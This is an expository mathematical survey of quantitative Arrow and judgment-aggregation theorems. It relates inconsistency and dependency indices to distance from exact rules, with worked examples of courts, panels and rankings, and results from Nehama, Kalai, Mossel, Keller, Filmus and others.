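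The conjunction agenda cannot have as tight a bound as the xor agenda, where distance is at most three times the index. Suppose a court of eleven requires eight votes to accept either premise and never finds anyone liable. Each premise passes on 232 of the 2,048 possible columns of votes, or 11.3 per cent. The court contradicts itself only when both pass, which happens on 232² = 53,824 profiles, or 1.3 per cent. The nearest exact rule always rejects one of the premises as well as liability, and it differs from the court's rule on 11.3 per cent of profiles. The index here is the square of the distance, so a theorem that guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 must assume an index of roughly 0.01 or less.

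For two premises, then, the requirement cannot be weaker than about ε², while Nehama's first proof needs ε⁵/n² with a very small constant. Nothing in the example suggests that the number of voters should matter. Nehama asked whether the dependence on n came from the conjunction agenda itself or only from his method, and Filmus notes that later proofs have removed it.

### The link with testing functions

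The xor theorem is closely related to a test in computer science, devised by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, of whether an unknown function f on strings of n binary digits is *linear*. This means that f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y) for all x and y, where ⊕ adds digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0. Checking every pair is impractical when n is large, so the test picks x and y at random and checks the equation for that pair only. If f passes with high probability, it is close to a linear function. The test also became important in the theory of proofs that a computer can check by reading only a few randomly chosen digits.

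In voting terms, x and y are the columns of votes on two premises, and f is the voting function of a systematic rule on the xor agenda. The test is the consistency test for that rule in different notation. The formula for the index becomes 1 − 2·IC = Σ f̂(S)³. The right-hand side is at most the largest coefficient, so f is within IC of a parity function. Nehama modelled his proof on Bellare and colleagues' analysis of the test. His theorem is more general because it allows a different function for each issue, whereas the original test involves only one.

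*Approximate Polymorphisms* (Chase, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of result for this test. If f always passes, it is linear, and if it nearly always passes, it is close to linear. If it passes only slightly more often than half the time, it still has some correlation with a linear function. Majority voting among eleven judges is at the third level. It passes on 57 per cent of profiles, so it must be correlated with some parity function, and in fact it agrees with each judge on 62 per cent of columns.

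Nehama also describes the general problem as one of combining tests. His theorems show that, for the agendas they cover, the consistency and independence tests together reveal whether a rule is close to one with both properties. However, the number of runs needed differs enormously between agendas. On the three-issue xor agenda, an independent rule at least 0.1 from every exact rule fails the consistency test at least once in thirty runs on average, so ninety runs detect it with a probability of about 95 per cent, whatever the number of voters. On the conjunction agenda, the bound with the factor of 10 guarantees only one failure in 10¹⁰ · n² runs. For a court of eleven, that is more than a trillion runs, so checking all 4,194,304 profiles would be far quicker.

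Parnas, Ron and Samorodnitsky had encountered the conjunction problem independently in computer science, while looking for a way to test whether a function is a dictatorship. The natural test checks that f returns yes half the time and that f(x ∧ y) = f(x) ∧ f(y) for random x and y. Apart from constant functions, only oligarchies satisfy the second condition exactly. An oligarchy of k members returns yes with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the first condition leaves only oligarchies with one member, which are dictatorships. They could not prove that this test works when the conditions hold only approximately, so they proposed a more complicated one. Nehama's theorem implies that the natural test works if the number of runs is allowed to grow with the number of voters. Filmus and colleagues later proved that it works without this allowance.

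## How much inconsistency Arrow's theorem forces when groups rank candidates

Rankings are the agenda for which researchers know the most about how quickly contradictions appear as a rule moves away from dictatorship, although Nehama's theorems do not cover them. Researchers learned this by studying rules that satisfy independence exactly and counting the cycles those rules produce.

### A formula for the probability of a cycle

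The candidates are a, b and c. As before, the issues are whether a is above b, b is above c and c is above a, so a cycle occurs when all three answers are the same. Under impartial culture, each voter holds each of the six rankings with probability one sixth. An independent rule applies functions f, g and h to the three columns of votes, x, y and z respectively. As in the xor proof, yes is 1 and no is −1.

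Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*, found a formula for the probability of a cycle under any such rule. It rests on a simple identity, which Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, sets out. For three answers p, q and r, the expression (1 + pq + qr + rp)/4 is 1 if they are all the same and 0 otherwise. Writing E for the average over all profiles, the inconsistency index is therefore

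IC = ¼ (1 + E[f(x)g(y)] + E[g(y)h(z)] + E[h(z)f(x)]).

Each average involves only two columns. A voter's answers on two issues agree in two of the six rankings and differ in four, so their product averages −1/3. Since voters are independent, the product χ_S(x)χ_T(y) of two parity functions averages (−1/3)^|S| if S and T are the same set, where |S| is the number of voters in it, and zero otherwise. Expanding f, g and h as before gives

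IC = ¼ [1 + Σ (−1/3)^|S| · (f̂(S)ĝ(S) + ĝ(S)ĥ(S) + ĥ(S)f̂(S))], summed over all sets S.

When groups rank candidates, the parity of k voters counts for only 1/3ᵏ, whereas every parity function counted equally on the xor agenda. A rule can therefore avoid cycles only if its weight is on parities of very few voters. The parity rule for three voters, which is always consistent on the xor agenda, produces a cycle on two ninths of profiles.

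With the coefficients given earlier for majority voting among three voters, the sum of f̂(S)²(−1/3)^|S| is −1/4 − 1/108 = −7/27. The index is therefore ¼(1 − 7/9) = 1/18, so majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 profiles.

In a large group, the margins of victory in the three contests are approximately normally distributed, and any two have a correlation of −1/3. They therefore have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(−1/3)/π, about 0.392. The product of two majority answers then averages 2 × 0.392 − 1, about −0.216, and the index tends to ¼(1 − 3 × 0.216), or about 8.8 per cent.

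| Inconsistency index of majority voting | 3 voters | 11 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of three candidates | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| Two premises and their conjunction | 0.094 | 0.216 | 0.25 |
| Two premises and their xor | 0.375 | 0.426 | 0.5 |

Mossel traces the limit for rankings to Guilbaud's 1952 work. As *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) points out, Guilbaud's result concerned only majority voting, so it quantified Condorcet's paradox but not Arrow's theorem. Kalai's formula applies to every independent rule.

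### Rules that treat the candidates alike

A rule is *neutral* if it treats all candidates alike. It then uses the same function f for every pair, and reversing every vote on a pair reverses the result, so f has nonzero coefficients only on sets with an odd number of voters. Let W be the sum of the squared coefficients on single voters. All other sets have at least three members, and their terms carry a factor of at most 1/27. The formula then gives

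IC ≥ ¼ [1 − W − (1 − W)/9] = (2/9)(1 − W).

If the rule never produces a cycle, W must be 1, and f is a weighted sum of individual votes. Changing one vote changes that sum by twice the voter's weight. But f can only stay the same or jump between −1 and 1, so every weight is 0, 1 or −1. Their squares add up to 1, so exactly one voter has any weight, and the group always follows that voter or always does the opposite. This proves Arrow's theorem for neutral rules. (In the rest of this section, "dictatorship" includes the rule that reverses one voter's ranking.)

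If cycles are rare, W is close to 1, and f is then close to a dictatorship by a theorem of Friedgut, Kalai and Naor. Kalai used this approach to prove that every *balanced* rule on three candidates with index IC lies within K·IC of a dictatorship, where K is a constant that does not depend on the number of voters. A rule is balanced if, for every pair of candidates, each wins on exactly half of all profiles.

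The minimum frequency of cycles grows linearly with a rule's distance from dictatorship, and a simple example shows that this bound can't be much better. Suppose eleven voters rank three candidates, and the group follows voter 1 on each pair unless the other ten all disagree. The result differs from voter 1's ranking on about one profile in 345. If voter 1 ranks a above b above c and the others all put c above a, the group usually has a cycle, because the others rarely all disagree with voter 1 on a second pair as well. Cycles occur on about one profile in 1,060, about a third as often as the result differs from voter 1's ranking.

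Rules that also treat voters alike must produce cycles at some minimum rate. Treating voters alike here means that, for any two voters, the electorate can be rearranged so that one takes the other's place without changing the rule's results. All single-voter coefficients are then equal, and W is largest under majority voting, where it tends to 2/π, or about 0.637. Putting this into the inequality gives Kalai's result that, in large groups, every neutral rule of this kind produces cycles on at least about 8.08 per cent of profiles. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz later raised this minimum to about 8.8 per cent, the rate under majority voting, by proving that, in the limit, no such rule produces cycles less often than majority voting does.

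Keller (2009), in *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions*, proved Kalai's conjecture that balanced, monotone rules produce cycles on at most a quarter of profiles. A group reaches this maximum if it lets a different voter decide each pair.

### Why unanimity is not enough

Balance excludes any rule that gives a candidate a head start, such as one that keeps an office-holder unless two thirds of the voters prefer a challenger. Arrow's theorem covers such rules, since it requires only that the group respect unanimous preferences on each pair of candidates. But that condition barely constrains the choice of rule once a group tolerates occasional cycles.

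The earlier rule returns one fixed ranking, except that it reverses any pair that all eleven voters reverse. It respects unanimity and almost never cycles. This rule differs from the fixed ranking on about 0.15 per cent of profiles, whereas any dictatorship differs from that ranking on five sixths of them. With 101 voters, the rule differs from the fixed ranking on about one profile in 10³⁰, and cycles are rarer still. A rule can therefore respect unanimity and almost never cycle without being close to a dictatorship.

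Unanimity constrains a rule only on profiles where everyone agrees about some pair, and in a large group such profiles are very unlikely. The replacement condition must concern typical profiles, so it requires each pairwise function to be far from constant, meaning that each candidate in a pair wins on at least some fixed share of profiles. The rule above fails this condition because the disadvantaged candidate wins only when every voter prefers that candidate.

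A theorem about approximation also needs a list of every exact rule that an approximate rule might be close to, including those that ignore unanimity. As Filmus notes, Mossel found them all. Mossel (2009), in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, proved that every independent rule that always returns a ranking sorts the candidates into fixed tiers, with everyone in a higher tier always above everyone in a lower one. Within a tier of three or more, one voter dictates the order. Within a tier of two, any non-constant function of the votes may decide the order. With three candidates, this leaves dictatorships and rules under which one candidate is always first or always last.

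The key step in the proof is that two different voters cannot each be able to decide a different pair. Suppose voter 1 can decide between a and b when the others vote x₂, …, xₙ on that pair, and voter 2 can decide between b and c when the others vote y₁, y₃, …, yₙ. On the third issue, let voter 1 give the opposite of y₁ and every other voter i give the opposite of xᵢ. Each voter then gives opposite answers on two issues, and so has a genuine ranking, whatever voter 1 says about a and b and whatever voter 2 says about b and c. The group's answer on the third issue is fixed. Voter 1 can make the group's first answer match it, and voter 2 can make the second match it, which completes a cycle.

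### From an exponential bound to a cubic one

For three candidates and n voters, the exact theorem guarantees only that a rule outside this list produces a cycle with probability at least 6⁻ⁿ. With eleven voters, that is one profile in 363 million. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, removed the dependence on n. If an independent rule for k candidates fails to return a ranking with probability below

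exp(−C/ε²¹),

where C is an absolute constant, then it lies within k²ε of a rule on the list. So if a rule is far from every dictatorship and far from constant on every pair, its cycles cannot become negligible however large the group is.

The proof restates the two-voter argument in terms of probabilities. Suppose voter 1 is often decisive between a and b, and voter 2 is often decisive between b and c. A cycle requires both to be decisive on the same profile. An inequality due to Borell shows that if each event has probability at least ε, they occur together with probability at least some fixed power of ε, even though the votes on the two pairs are negatively correlated. The two voters then hold the rankings that complete the cycle with probability at least 1/36.

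If no voter has much influence on more than one pair, Mossel compares the rule with one that acts on normally distributed margins, as in the calculation for majority voting. If one voter does, the proof splits the profiles into six groups by that voter's ranking and treats each group separately.

The theorem's weakness is that its bound is extremely small. For ε = 0.1, the exponent is −C × 10²¹. Mossel expected the true bound to be a fixed power of ε, and Keller (2010) proved this in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. If an independent rule fails to return a ranking with probability at most C(ε/k²)³, where C is a different constant, then it lies within ε of an exact rule. The exponent 3 is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

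At a cubic rate, halving a rule's distance from the exact rules divides the guaranteed minimum of cycles by eight. Keller showed that some rules have this few cycles, using thresholds like those in the following example.

Suppose a group of eleven voters has the default ranking a, b, c. The group reverses a and b if at least eight voters prefer b to a, reverses b and c if at least eight prefer c to b, and always keeps a above c. Its ranking contains a cycle exactly when it makes both reversals. The nearest rules that satisfy independence and never produce a cycle either always put a first or always put c last.

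| Votes needed to reverse a pair | Distance from the nearest exact rule | Profiles with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 11 | 11.3% | 1 in 283 |
| 9 of 11 | 3.3% | 1 in 8,064 |
| 10 of 11 | 0.6% | 1 in 731,000 |

Between the first two rows, the distance falls by a factor of 3.5 and the frequency of cycles by a factor of 29. If the two reversals were unrelated, cycles would fall with the square of the distance, by a factor of 12, as contradictions do for a similar threshold rule on the conjunction agenda. But a voter who wants one reversal is less likely to want the other, so two large majorities seldom coincide. (An exact cube would give a factor of 41. The logarithmic factors and the small number of voters account for the difference.)

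These rules have so few cycles partly because c can never beat a. If every pairwise function must be at least ε away from both constants and dictatorships, the exponent in Keller's bound falls from 3 towards 9/8 as ε shrinks. It can't fall to 1, because Keller had already constructed rules for large groups under which every candidate sometimes beats every other, but the probability of a cycle is less than any chosen fraction of the smallest probability that one candidate beats another.

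The constant in the cubic theorem is extremely small. For three candidates, the theorem allows a cycle rate of at most ε³/50,000 or C, whichever is lower. With ε = 0.1, the first figure is 2 × 10⁻⁸, but C is the one that matters. It equals

exp(−C′ · 2^10,500,063),

where C′ is the constant from Mossel's theorem. The power of two in the exponent has more than three million digits. Unless C′ is itself minute, the old guarantee of 6⁻ⁿ is stronger for any electorate that could ever exist.

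Keller explains that C is so small because the proof relies on Mossel's theorem for every rule that is not extremely close to an exact one. He leaves open the problem of finding a direct proof that would give a reasonable constant. The cubic theorem therefore describes how the minimum shrinks near the exact rules, but gives no useful number for a real committee.

Mossel also has a bound with ordinary constants, but it depends on n. For three candidates, it guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 if the cycle rate is below about 4 × 10⁻¹¹/n³. When n is eleven, that threshold is still less than the weight of one profile. For neutral rules, however, the inequality IC ≥ (2/9)(1 − W) applies to groups of any size and has no hidden constant.

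### Keeping the ranking and relaxing independence

A group that has to publish a ranking cannot accept any cycles, so it must give up some independence. Falik and Friedgut (2012) study this case in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach*, but with a different version of independence. Arrow's condition concerns pairs of candidates, whereas theirs requires that each candidate's place in the group's ranking depend only on the places the voters give that candidate. For three or more candidates, the only rules that satisfy it exactly are constant rules and those that copy one voter's ranking, possibly after a fixed rearrangement of the positions, such as always putting that voter's first choice last.

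To measure violations, Falik and Friedgut draw a random profile, redraw one voter's ranking, and record a violation if that voter leaves some candidate in the same place but the group moves that candidate. They then sum the probability of a violation over all voters and candidates. If the total is at most ε and there are m candidates, the rule is within a constant multiple of m⁸ε of an exact one. For the dependency index, Nehama instead redraws all the voters' rankings at once.

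Suppose a group adopts voter 1's ranking when voter 2 puts a first, and voter 3's ranking otherwise. Redrawing the ranking of voter 1 or voter 3 never causes a violation, but redrawing voter 2's can. If voter 2 keeps b second while moving a from first to last, the group switches from voter 1's ranking to voter 3's, which may change b's place in the group's ranking. The same can happen when voter 2 keeps b last, and both cases apply equally to c. The violations total 4/27, or about 0.15. This rule never cycles, and it differs from a dictatorship of voter 3 on 5/18 of profiles, or about 28 per cent.

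Keller asked for a theorem relating the probability of a cycle to a rule's distance from Arrow's version of independence. Nehama's repair, which works for any agenda, provides one.

It also gives a concrete figure for eleven voters using a rule that always returns a ranking of three candidates and treats all voters and all candidates alike. Repairing this rule in the same way, but settling any ties by majority, produces an independent rule that still treats all voters and candidates alike. W is at most 0.666, its value for majority voting among eleven, so the repaired rule has a cycle on at least 7.4 per cent of profiles. The original never has a cycle, so the two rules differ on at least that many profiles. For any one pair of candidates, the share of profiles on which the rules differ is at most the dependency index. There are three pairs, so the index is at least 0.025. This means that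 if the votes between a and b stay fixed and the rest of the voters' rankings are redrawn, the group changes its order of a and b at least one time in forty.

A similar argument puts a lower limit on strategic voting in elections that choose one winner. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) consider a voter who replaces an honest ranking with a random one, and measure how often the voter prefers the new winner. If such changes rarely succeed, the choice between candidates a and b depends little on what voters think of a third candidate c. Such a rule yields an independent ranking rule with few cycles, to which the theorems of Kalai, Mossel and Keller apply. For a rule at least ε from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners, the sum of all voters' success probabilities is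 at least a constant times ε⁶. For neutral rules, the lower limit is of order ε². These exponents are twice those in the corresponding theorems about cycles, and the constant for general rules is again extremely small.

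## From two kinds of agenda to every yes-or-no agenda

The bounds in Mossel's and Keller's theorems about rankings do not depend on the number of voters. Nehama's bound for the conjunction agenda gets weaker as the group grows, and he did not know whether this was due to the agenda or his proof. His theorems also left open whether a group with some other agenda could gain from relaxing both conditions, because the agenda allowed rules that nearly satisfy consistency and independence but are far from every rule that satisfies them exactly. Later papers settled both questions for yes-or-no issues. The bound need not depend on the number of voters, and no agenda lets a group gain in this way, except in a limited sense when the group insists on using the same voting function for every issue.

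### Conjunction in groups of any size

Filmus and colleagues removed the bound's dependence on the number of voters. They proved that for every distance ε > 0 there is a threshold δ > 0 that works for groups of every size. If an independent rule on the conjunction agenda gives inconsistent results on at most a share δ of profiles, then on each issue it lies within ε of an exactly consistent rule.

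Their proof studies one column of votes at a time. Suppose a court uses the same voting function f for every issue. Fix the column x of votes on the contract and draw the column y of votes on the breach at random. The probability that liability passes is then

(Tf)(x) = E_y[f(x ∧ y)].

The operator T is a *one-sided noise operator*. It turns some yes votes into no but never the reverse, because a judge who rejects the contract cannot favour liability. Ordinary noise changes votes in both directions.

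In a consistent court, liability passes exactly when both premises do. So if the contract fails, the probability that liability passes is 0. If the contract passes, the probability is λ, the share of columns on which f returns yes. Hence Tf = λf, so f is an eigenfunction of T. If the court is inconsistent on a share IC of profiles, Tf and λf differ by at most IC on average.

With majority voting among three judges, for example, λ is 1/2. If all three judges accept the contract, liability passes with probability 1/2, as it should. If exactly two accept it, liability passes only if both also accept the breach, which has probability 1/4, so the gap is 1/4. Three of the eight columns have exactly two yes votes, so the average gap is 3/8 × 1/4 = 6/64, which is the inconsistency index found earlier.

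With ordinary noise, the rest of the proof would be short, because eigenfunctions with different eigenvalues are uncorrelated. But the yes-or-no eigenfunctions of T are oligarchies, which are correlated, and T also has approximate eigenfunctions that do not resemble oligarchies. For example, suppose a large court uses two tests. If an issue gets at least a third of the votes, the court accepts it when at least one of judges 1 and 2 supports it. If the issue gets fewer votes, the court accepts it when exactly one of those two judges supports it. About half the judges support each premise and about a quarter support liability, so the court almost always applies the first test to the premises and the second to liability. Whenever the contract passes, liability passes with probability 1/2, so the court's rule f has Tf close to ½f. But f returns yes on three quarters of premise columns, so a consistent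 rule would need eigenvalue 3/4 instead of 1/2, and this court contradicts itself on 3/16 of profiles.

Filmus and colleagues therefore treated the two parts as separate functions, g for the premises and f for liability, and found every exact solution of Tf = λg. Unless both functions are zero, each solution is defined by a collection of disjoint sets of voters. The function g returns yes if every set contains at least one yes vote, and f returns yes if every set contains an odd number of yes votes. If f is also monotone, every set has one member, and f and g are the same oligarchy. A nearly consistent rule is close enough to monotone for this to apply.

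To get from exact solutions to approximate ones, they first showed that g depends almost entirely on a few voters. Averaging over y removes most of the dependence on parities of many voters, so almost all of Tf's Fourier weight is on small sets of voters. The same is true of g, because g is close to Tf/λ. By a theorem of Bourgain, a yes-or-no function with this property is close to one that depends on a limited number of voters, however large the group is. With so few voters, a small enough error must be zero, as in Nehama's proof.

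The same method applies to courts that tolerate one kind of contradiction more than the other. Suppose f is monotone and the court almost never finds the defendant liable without accepting both premises. It may accept both premises and still reject liability, but once it has accepted the contract premise, the probability that it finds liability must be roughly the same whatever the exact votes on that premise were. Filmus and colleagues show that f must then be close to an oligarchy or a constant. The second kind of contradiction, in which the court accepts both premises but rejects liability, is therefore also rare.

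If the court requires only that this probability stay above some minimum, more rules qualify. Majority voting among three fixed judges never passes liability unless both premises pass, and when the contract passes, liability also passes at least a quarter of the time. Filmus and colleagues prove that any such rule is close to a monotone rule that depends on a few voters. Majority voting in a large court does not qualify, because liability almost never passes.

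### Other conclusions

Chase and colleagues extended the result, under impartial culture, to every truth-functional agenda with a single conclusion. One such agenda, which Nehama's theorem does not cover, has three premises and the conclusion "at least two of the premises hold".

Their proof starts from the fact that, unless the conclusion is an xor of its premises or the negation of one, certain answers to some of the premises settle it, whatever the answers to the rest. In the contract case, a judge who rejects the contract must reject liability, regardless of what they think about the breach. Suppose we draw a random profile and then redraw the votes on breach of only the judges who reject the contract. No vote on liability changes, so an independent rule gives the same verdict on liability. If the court accepts the contract, consistency requires its answer on breach to match that verdict,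 so that answer cannot change either, even though we redrew about half the votes on breach.

Majority voting fails this test. In a large court, redrawing half the votes reverses the majority on breach with probability 1/3. The contract passes half the time, so on about one sixth of draws at least one of the two profiles is contradictory. The inconsistency index must therefore be at least 1/12. (It is in fact close to 1/4.)

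For other rules, Chase and colleagues use the "It Ain't Over Till It's Over" theorem. According to this theorem, if a voting function is far from constant and no voter has much influence on it, fixing most of the votes at random usually leaves the result open. A nearly consistent rule therefore cannot use such a function to decide the premise. If some voters have a lot of influence, a lemma by Jones gives a limited set of voters such that, for nearly all ways they might vote, nobody else has much influence on the result once their votes are fixed. (The lemma ignores influence that comes only from parities of many voters.) The result is then nearly constant once those few have voted. The rule is therefore close to one that depends only on them, and the rest of the argument follows from the exact theorems.

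For the conclusion "at least two of the three premises hold", this leaves two kinds of rule. Under the first, the group always gives the same answers as one particular voter, or always gives the opposite answers. Under the second, the group fixes enough answers in advance to settle the conclusion. For example, it may always accept the first two premises and the conclusion, and decide the third premise in any way.

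### The exception for "not both"

The result changes if the nearby exact rule must also be systematic. Suppose a medical panel votes on whether a patient has taken drug A, whether the patient has taken drug B, and whether the patient is safe from an interaction between them. The patient is safe unless he or she has taken both. The consistent opinions are

{001, 011, 101, 110}.

The only rules on this agenda that are both systematic and exactly consistent are dictatorships. But now suppose that a panel of 1,000 members uses the following voting function for every issue:

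- If at most 600 members say yes, the panel says yes when members 1 and 2 both do.
- If more than 600 members say yes, the panel says yes when at least one of those two does.

Under impartial culture, about half the members say yes to each premise and about three quarters say yes to the conclusion. The panel therefore almost always uses the first test for the premises and the second for the conclusion. It finds that the patient has taken both drugs exactly when members 1 and 2 each believe this. Both then deny that the patient is safe, so the panel denies it too. Otherwise, at least one of them thinks the patient is safe, and the panel agrees.

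A contradiction can arise only if a premise gets more than 600 votes or the conclusion gets 600 or fewer, which happens on fewer than one profile in a billion. Yet the rule differs from the nearest dictatorship on about 44 per cent (7/16) of profiles. Adding members makes contradictions rarer without bringing the rule any closer to a dictatorship.

A 60 per cent threshold on every issue is also almost always consistent and far from any dictatorship, but it is of little use because it nearly always returns 001.

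If different issues may have different voting functions, each of these rules is close to an exact rule, one that is perfectly consistent and independent. The first is close to the exact rule that requires both members' agreement for each premise but only one member's for the conclusion. The first rule formally uses a single voting function, but the panel can tell from the number of yes votes which kind of issue it is deciding, and two people still make every decision. The exception therefore matters for the mathematics of systematic rules, but it doesn't let a group share power more widely.

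Chase and colleagues call a pair of functions a *skew polymorphism* if a group can stay exactly consistent by using one for all the premises and the other for the conclusion. Apart from pairs in which each function is constant or depends on only one voter, they show that the two functions can differ by more than a reversal only when the conclusion is "not all of the premises hold" or its mirror image, "none of the premises holds". With "none", "both members" and "at least one member" swap roles. For the contract agenda, the two functions must be identical, so the group cannot use the number of yes votes in this way.

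### Every yes-or-no agenda

Alekseev and Filmus proved the general theorem in 2025, using a concept from universal algebra. A *polymorphism* of a set of strings is a function that, applied digit by digit to any strings in the set, produces a string in the set. In voting terms, it is the voting function of a consistent systematic rule. A *generalised polymorphism* may use a different function for each digit, so it is a consistent independent rule.

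Their theorem covers every non-empty set of consistent opinions and every distribution that gives each of these opinions a positive probability, as long as voters draw their opinions independently. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if an independent rule is inconsistent with probability at most δ, some exactly consistent independent rule lies within ε of it on each issue. The value of δ depends on the agenda, the distribution and ε, but not on the number of voters.

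The theorem also covers agendas with no premises or conclusions. Suppose a board must choose exactly one of three sites and votes on each site separately, so the consistent opinions are 100, 010 and 001. The only exact rules are dictatorships and rules that always choose the same site. Majority voting among three members chooses no site when each member votes for a different one, which happens on 6 of the 27 profiles. By the theorem, any independent rule that almost always chooses exactly one site must be close to one of these exact rules, however large the board is.

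The proof is easiest to follow on an agenda where changing a yes to a no can never make an opinion inconsistent. Suppose a foundation votes on two projects but can afford only one, so the consistent opinions are 00, 10 and 01. We use Jones's lemma to pick out a few influential voters. For each way they might vote, we look at how the other votes affect the result. If a project then passes only rarely, or if some other voter still has too much influence over whether it passes, we change the foundation's answer on it to no. This changes few results in total and cannot make the foundation's opinion inconsistent.

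Suppose that both projects could still pass together after this rounding. Given those votes by the influential few, each project must then pass fairly often, and none of the remaining voters has much influence. It follows that the original rule would have accepted both on at least some fixed share of profiles, which contradicts the assumption that its index was small. The rounded rule is therefore exactly consistent. (Many rules are exactly consistent on this agenda, including majority voting, so the theorem does not always lead to dictatorships or oligarchies.)

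On most agendas, neither yes nor no is always safe. Alekseev and Filmus first deal with issues linked by a parity requirement, as on the xor agenda, where the voting functions must be close to parities. For the other issues, they fix most of the remaining votes at random and leave some voters undecided, each on a single issue. They then fix any answer that is now almost certain and leave the rest open. Since no voter is undecided on two issues, the open answers vary independently. If the open answers could still form a contradiction, the original rule would have produced one too often. Some choice of the random votes gives a rule that is exactly consistent and close to the original.

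This rounding treats each issue separately, so it may turn a systematic rule into a non-systematic one, as it must for the medical panel's rule. Alekseev and Filmus leave open whether one can always avoid this when all issues have the same expected share of yes votes. They prove that one can on xor agendas and on agendas like the foundation's.

The theorem also applies to sorting objects into families. Filmus uses it to show that a rule must be close to an oligarchy if it is almost always consistent and puts each pair of objects together on more than a minimum share of profiles. Without that minimum, some rules that are always consistent divide the objects into fixed groups and never put objects from different groups together. Each group of three or more then has its own oligarchy or always stays together, while a group of two may use any voting function.

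Nehama's repair step extends the general theorem to rules that are only approximately independent. He proved the step under impartial culture, but the earlier calculation works for any distribution, as long as both indices use the same one. So for every yes-or-no agenda and every distribution the theorem covers, a rule that is nearly consistent and nearly independent must be close to one that is exactly consistent and independent.

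### How small the indices must be

The general theorem gives no useful number for a real committee, because its proof may need an enormous set of influential voters. If too much influence remains outside the set, Jones's lemma adds one more voter for each way the voters already in the set might vote. A set of L voters can therefore grow to L + 2ᴸ in one round. An empty set can grow to 1, 3, 11 and then 2,059 voters in the first four rounds, and to a 620-digit number in the fifth. The number of rounds does not depend on the size of the group, but it increases as ε shrinks. The index must be smaller than the probability that all these voters hold one particular combination of opinions, so 1/δ is a tower of exponentials whose height also grows as ε shrinks.

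Choosing influential voters one at a time, with each choice depending on how the previous ones voted, gives better rates for some agendas because each round adds only one voter to any sequence.

| Agenda | Index known to guarantee a distance of ε |
|---|---|
| Xor | proportional to ε |
| "At least two of three premises hold" (systematic rules) | proportional to ε |
| Rankings (impartial culture) | proportional to ε³, with a minute constant |
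| Two premises and their conjunction | exponentially small in a power of 1/ε |
| Agendas where changing yes to no is always safe | exponentially small in a power of 1/ε |
| Any single conclusion | doubly exponentially small |
| Any yes-or-no agenda | tower-type |

Chase and colleagues prove the second row as follows. Let p be the share of columns on which the voting function returns yes. Under impartial culture, each vote on a premise or the conclusion is a fair coin toss, so each premise passes with probability p, and so does the conclusion. In a consistent group, the conclusion passes when at least two premises do, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. The two probabilities are equal only if p is 0, 1/2 or 1, so a nearly consistent rule must have p close to one of these values.

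If p is close to 0 or 1, the voting function is nearly constant. If p is close to 1/2, the group's answer on a premise has a correlation of about 1/2 with its answer on the conclusion. For the parity of k voters, the corresponding correlation is 1/2ᵏ, which equals 1/2 only when k is 1. The function must therefore have almost all its Fourier weight on single voters, so it nearly always follows or reverses one voter.

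Alekseev and Filmus conjecture that the best rate for the general theorem is polynomial in ε, or even linear. It cannot be linear for every agenda, because Keller's cubic rate for rankings is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. No single power of ε can work for every agenda either. For the court described earlier, which requires eight of eleven votes for each of two premises and never finds anyone liable, the index is the square of the distance. With k premises, the index is the kth power of the distance, so the exponent must grow with the number of premises.

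For rules that treat voters alike or have a simple formula, a direct calculation like those in earlier sections is much more informative than the general theorem. The theorem does rule out any sequence of rules for ever larger groups whose indices both tend to zero while the rules stay a fixed distance from every exact rule.

### Rules that are consistent only most of the time

A group might accept contradictions much more often than these theorems allow. For the conjunction agenda, Chase and colleagues found that a systematic rule can be consistent on up to about 81.5 per cent of profiles without being tied to a few voters.

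If a rule exceeds this threshold by some fixed margin, its voting function must agree with a constant answer, or with a parity of a few voters or its negation, on noticeably more than half of all columns. The number of these voters and the strength of the agreement depend only on the margin, not on the size of the group. This condition is much weaker than being close to an oligarchy. For example, a court of 1,001 judges that follows the majority of three fixed judges is consistent on 90.6 per cent of profiles, and its answer on each premise agrees with each of those three judges three quarters of the time.

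Filmus and colleagues had suggested 75 per cent as the natural threshold, which is also the rate that majority voting approaches in large courts. The higher figure comes from combining majority votes on the premises with the lower threshold for liability described earlier, which is about 26 per cent of the votes in a court of 1,001. This combination lowers the inconsistency index in large courts from 0.25 to about 0.185.

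This rule gives nobody special power, and it is reasonable if the court may treat liability differently from the premises. It is very strange as a systematic rule, because the court would have to accept an issue with 300 supporters, which looks like a vote on liability, and reject one with 450, which looks like a vote on a premise.

The threshold varies between agendas. For xor it is 50 per cent. For every other single conclusion that really depends on two or more premises, it is below 100 per cent, but its exact value may be hard to calculate.

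### More than two answers

Less is known when an issue can have three or more answers. Suppose editors must sort four articles into three sections of a journal, leaving no section empty, and vote on each article separately. The combined plan may leave a section empty even though every editor's plan fills all three.

Filmus (2026) studies this problem for any number of categories and at least as many objects, except for two objects and two categories, where each object's category determines the other's and many rules are therefore exactly consistent. Filmus assumes that the distribution of opinions gives every permitted classification a positive probability and treats all categories alike. He proves that if a rule almost never leaves a category empty, and the result for each object is far from constant, then the rule is close to copying one voter's classification, possibly with the categories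 renamed in a fixed way. The permitted failure rate again does not depend on the number of voters.

With three objects and two categories, this is equivalent to the ranking problem for three candidates. The only forbidden results put all the objects in the same category, and they correspond to 000 and 111 in the ranking problem. Majority voting among three voters therefore leaves a category empty on one profile in 18.

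When there are more objects than categories, the theorem follows from a version of Alekseev and Filmus's result for more than two answers. That version requires the agenda to be *flexible*, meaning that for each issue, some consistent opinion stays consistent however its answer on that issue is changed. The editors' agenda is flexible because, once three articles fill the three sections, the fourth can go in any section.

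If there are as many objects as categories, moving one object always leaves a category empty, so the agenda is not flexible. Falik and Friedgut studied one such problem, giving three candidates three different places in a ranking. Filmus needed a separate proof for this case.

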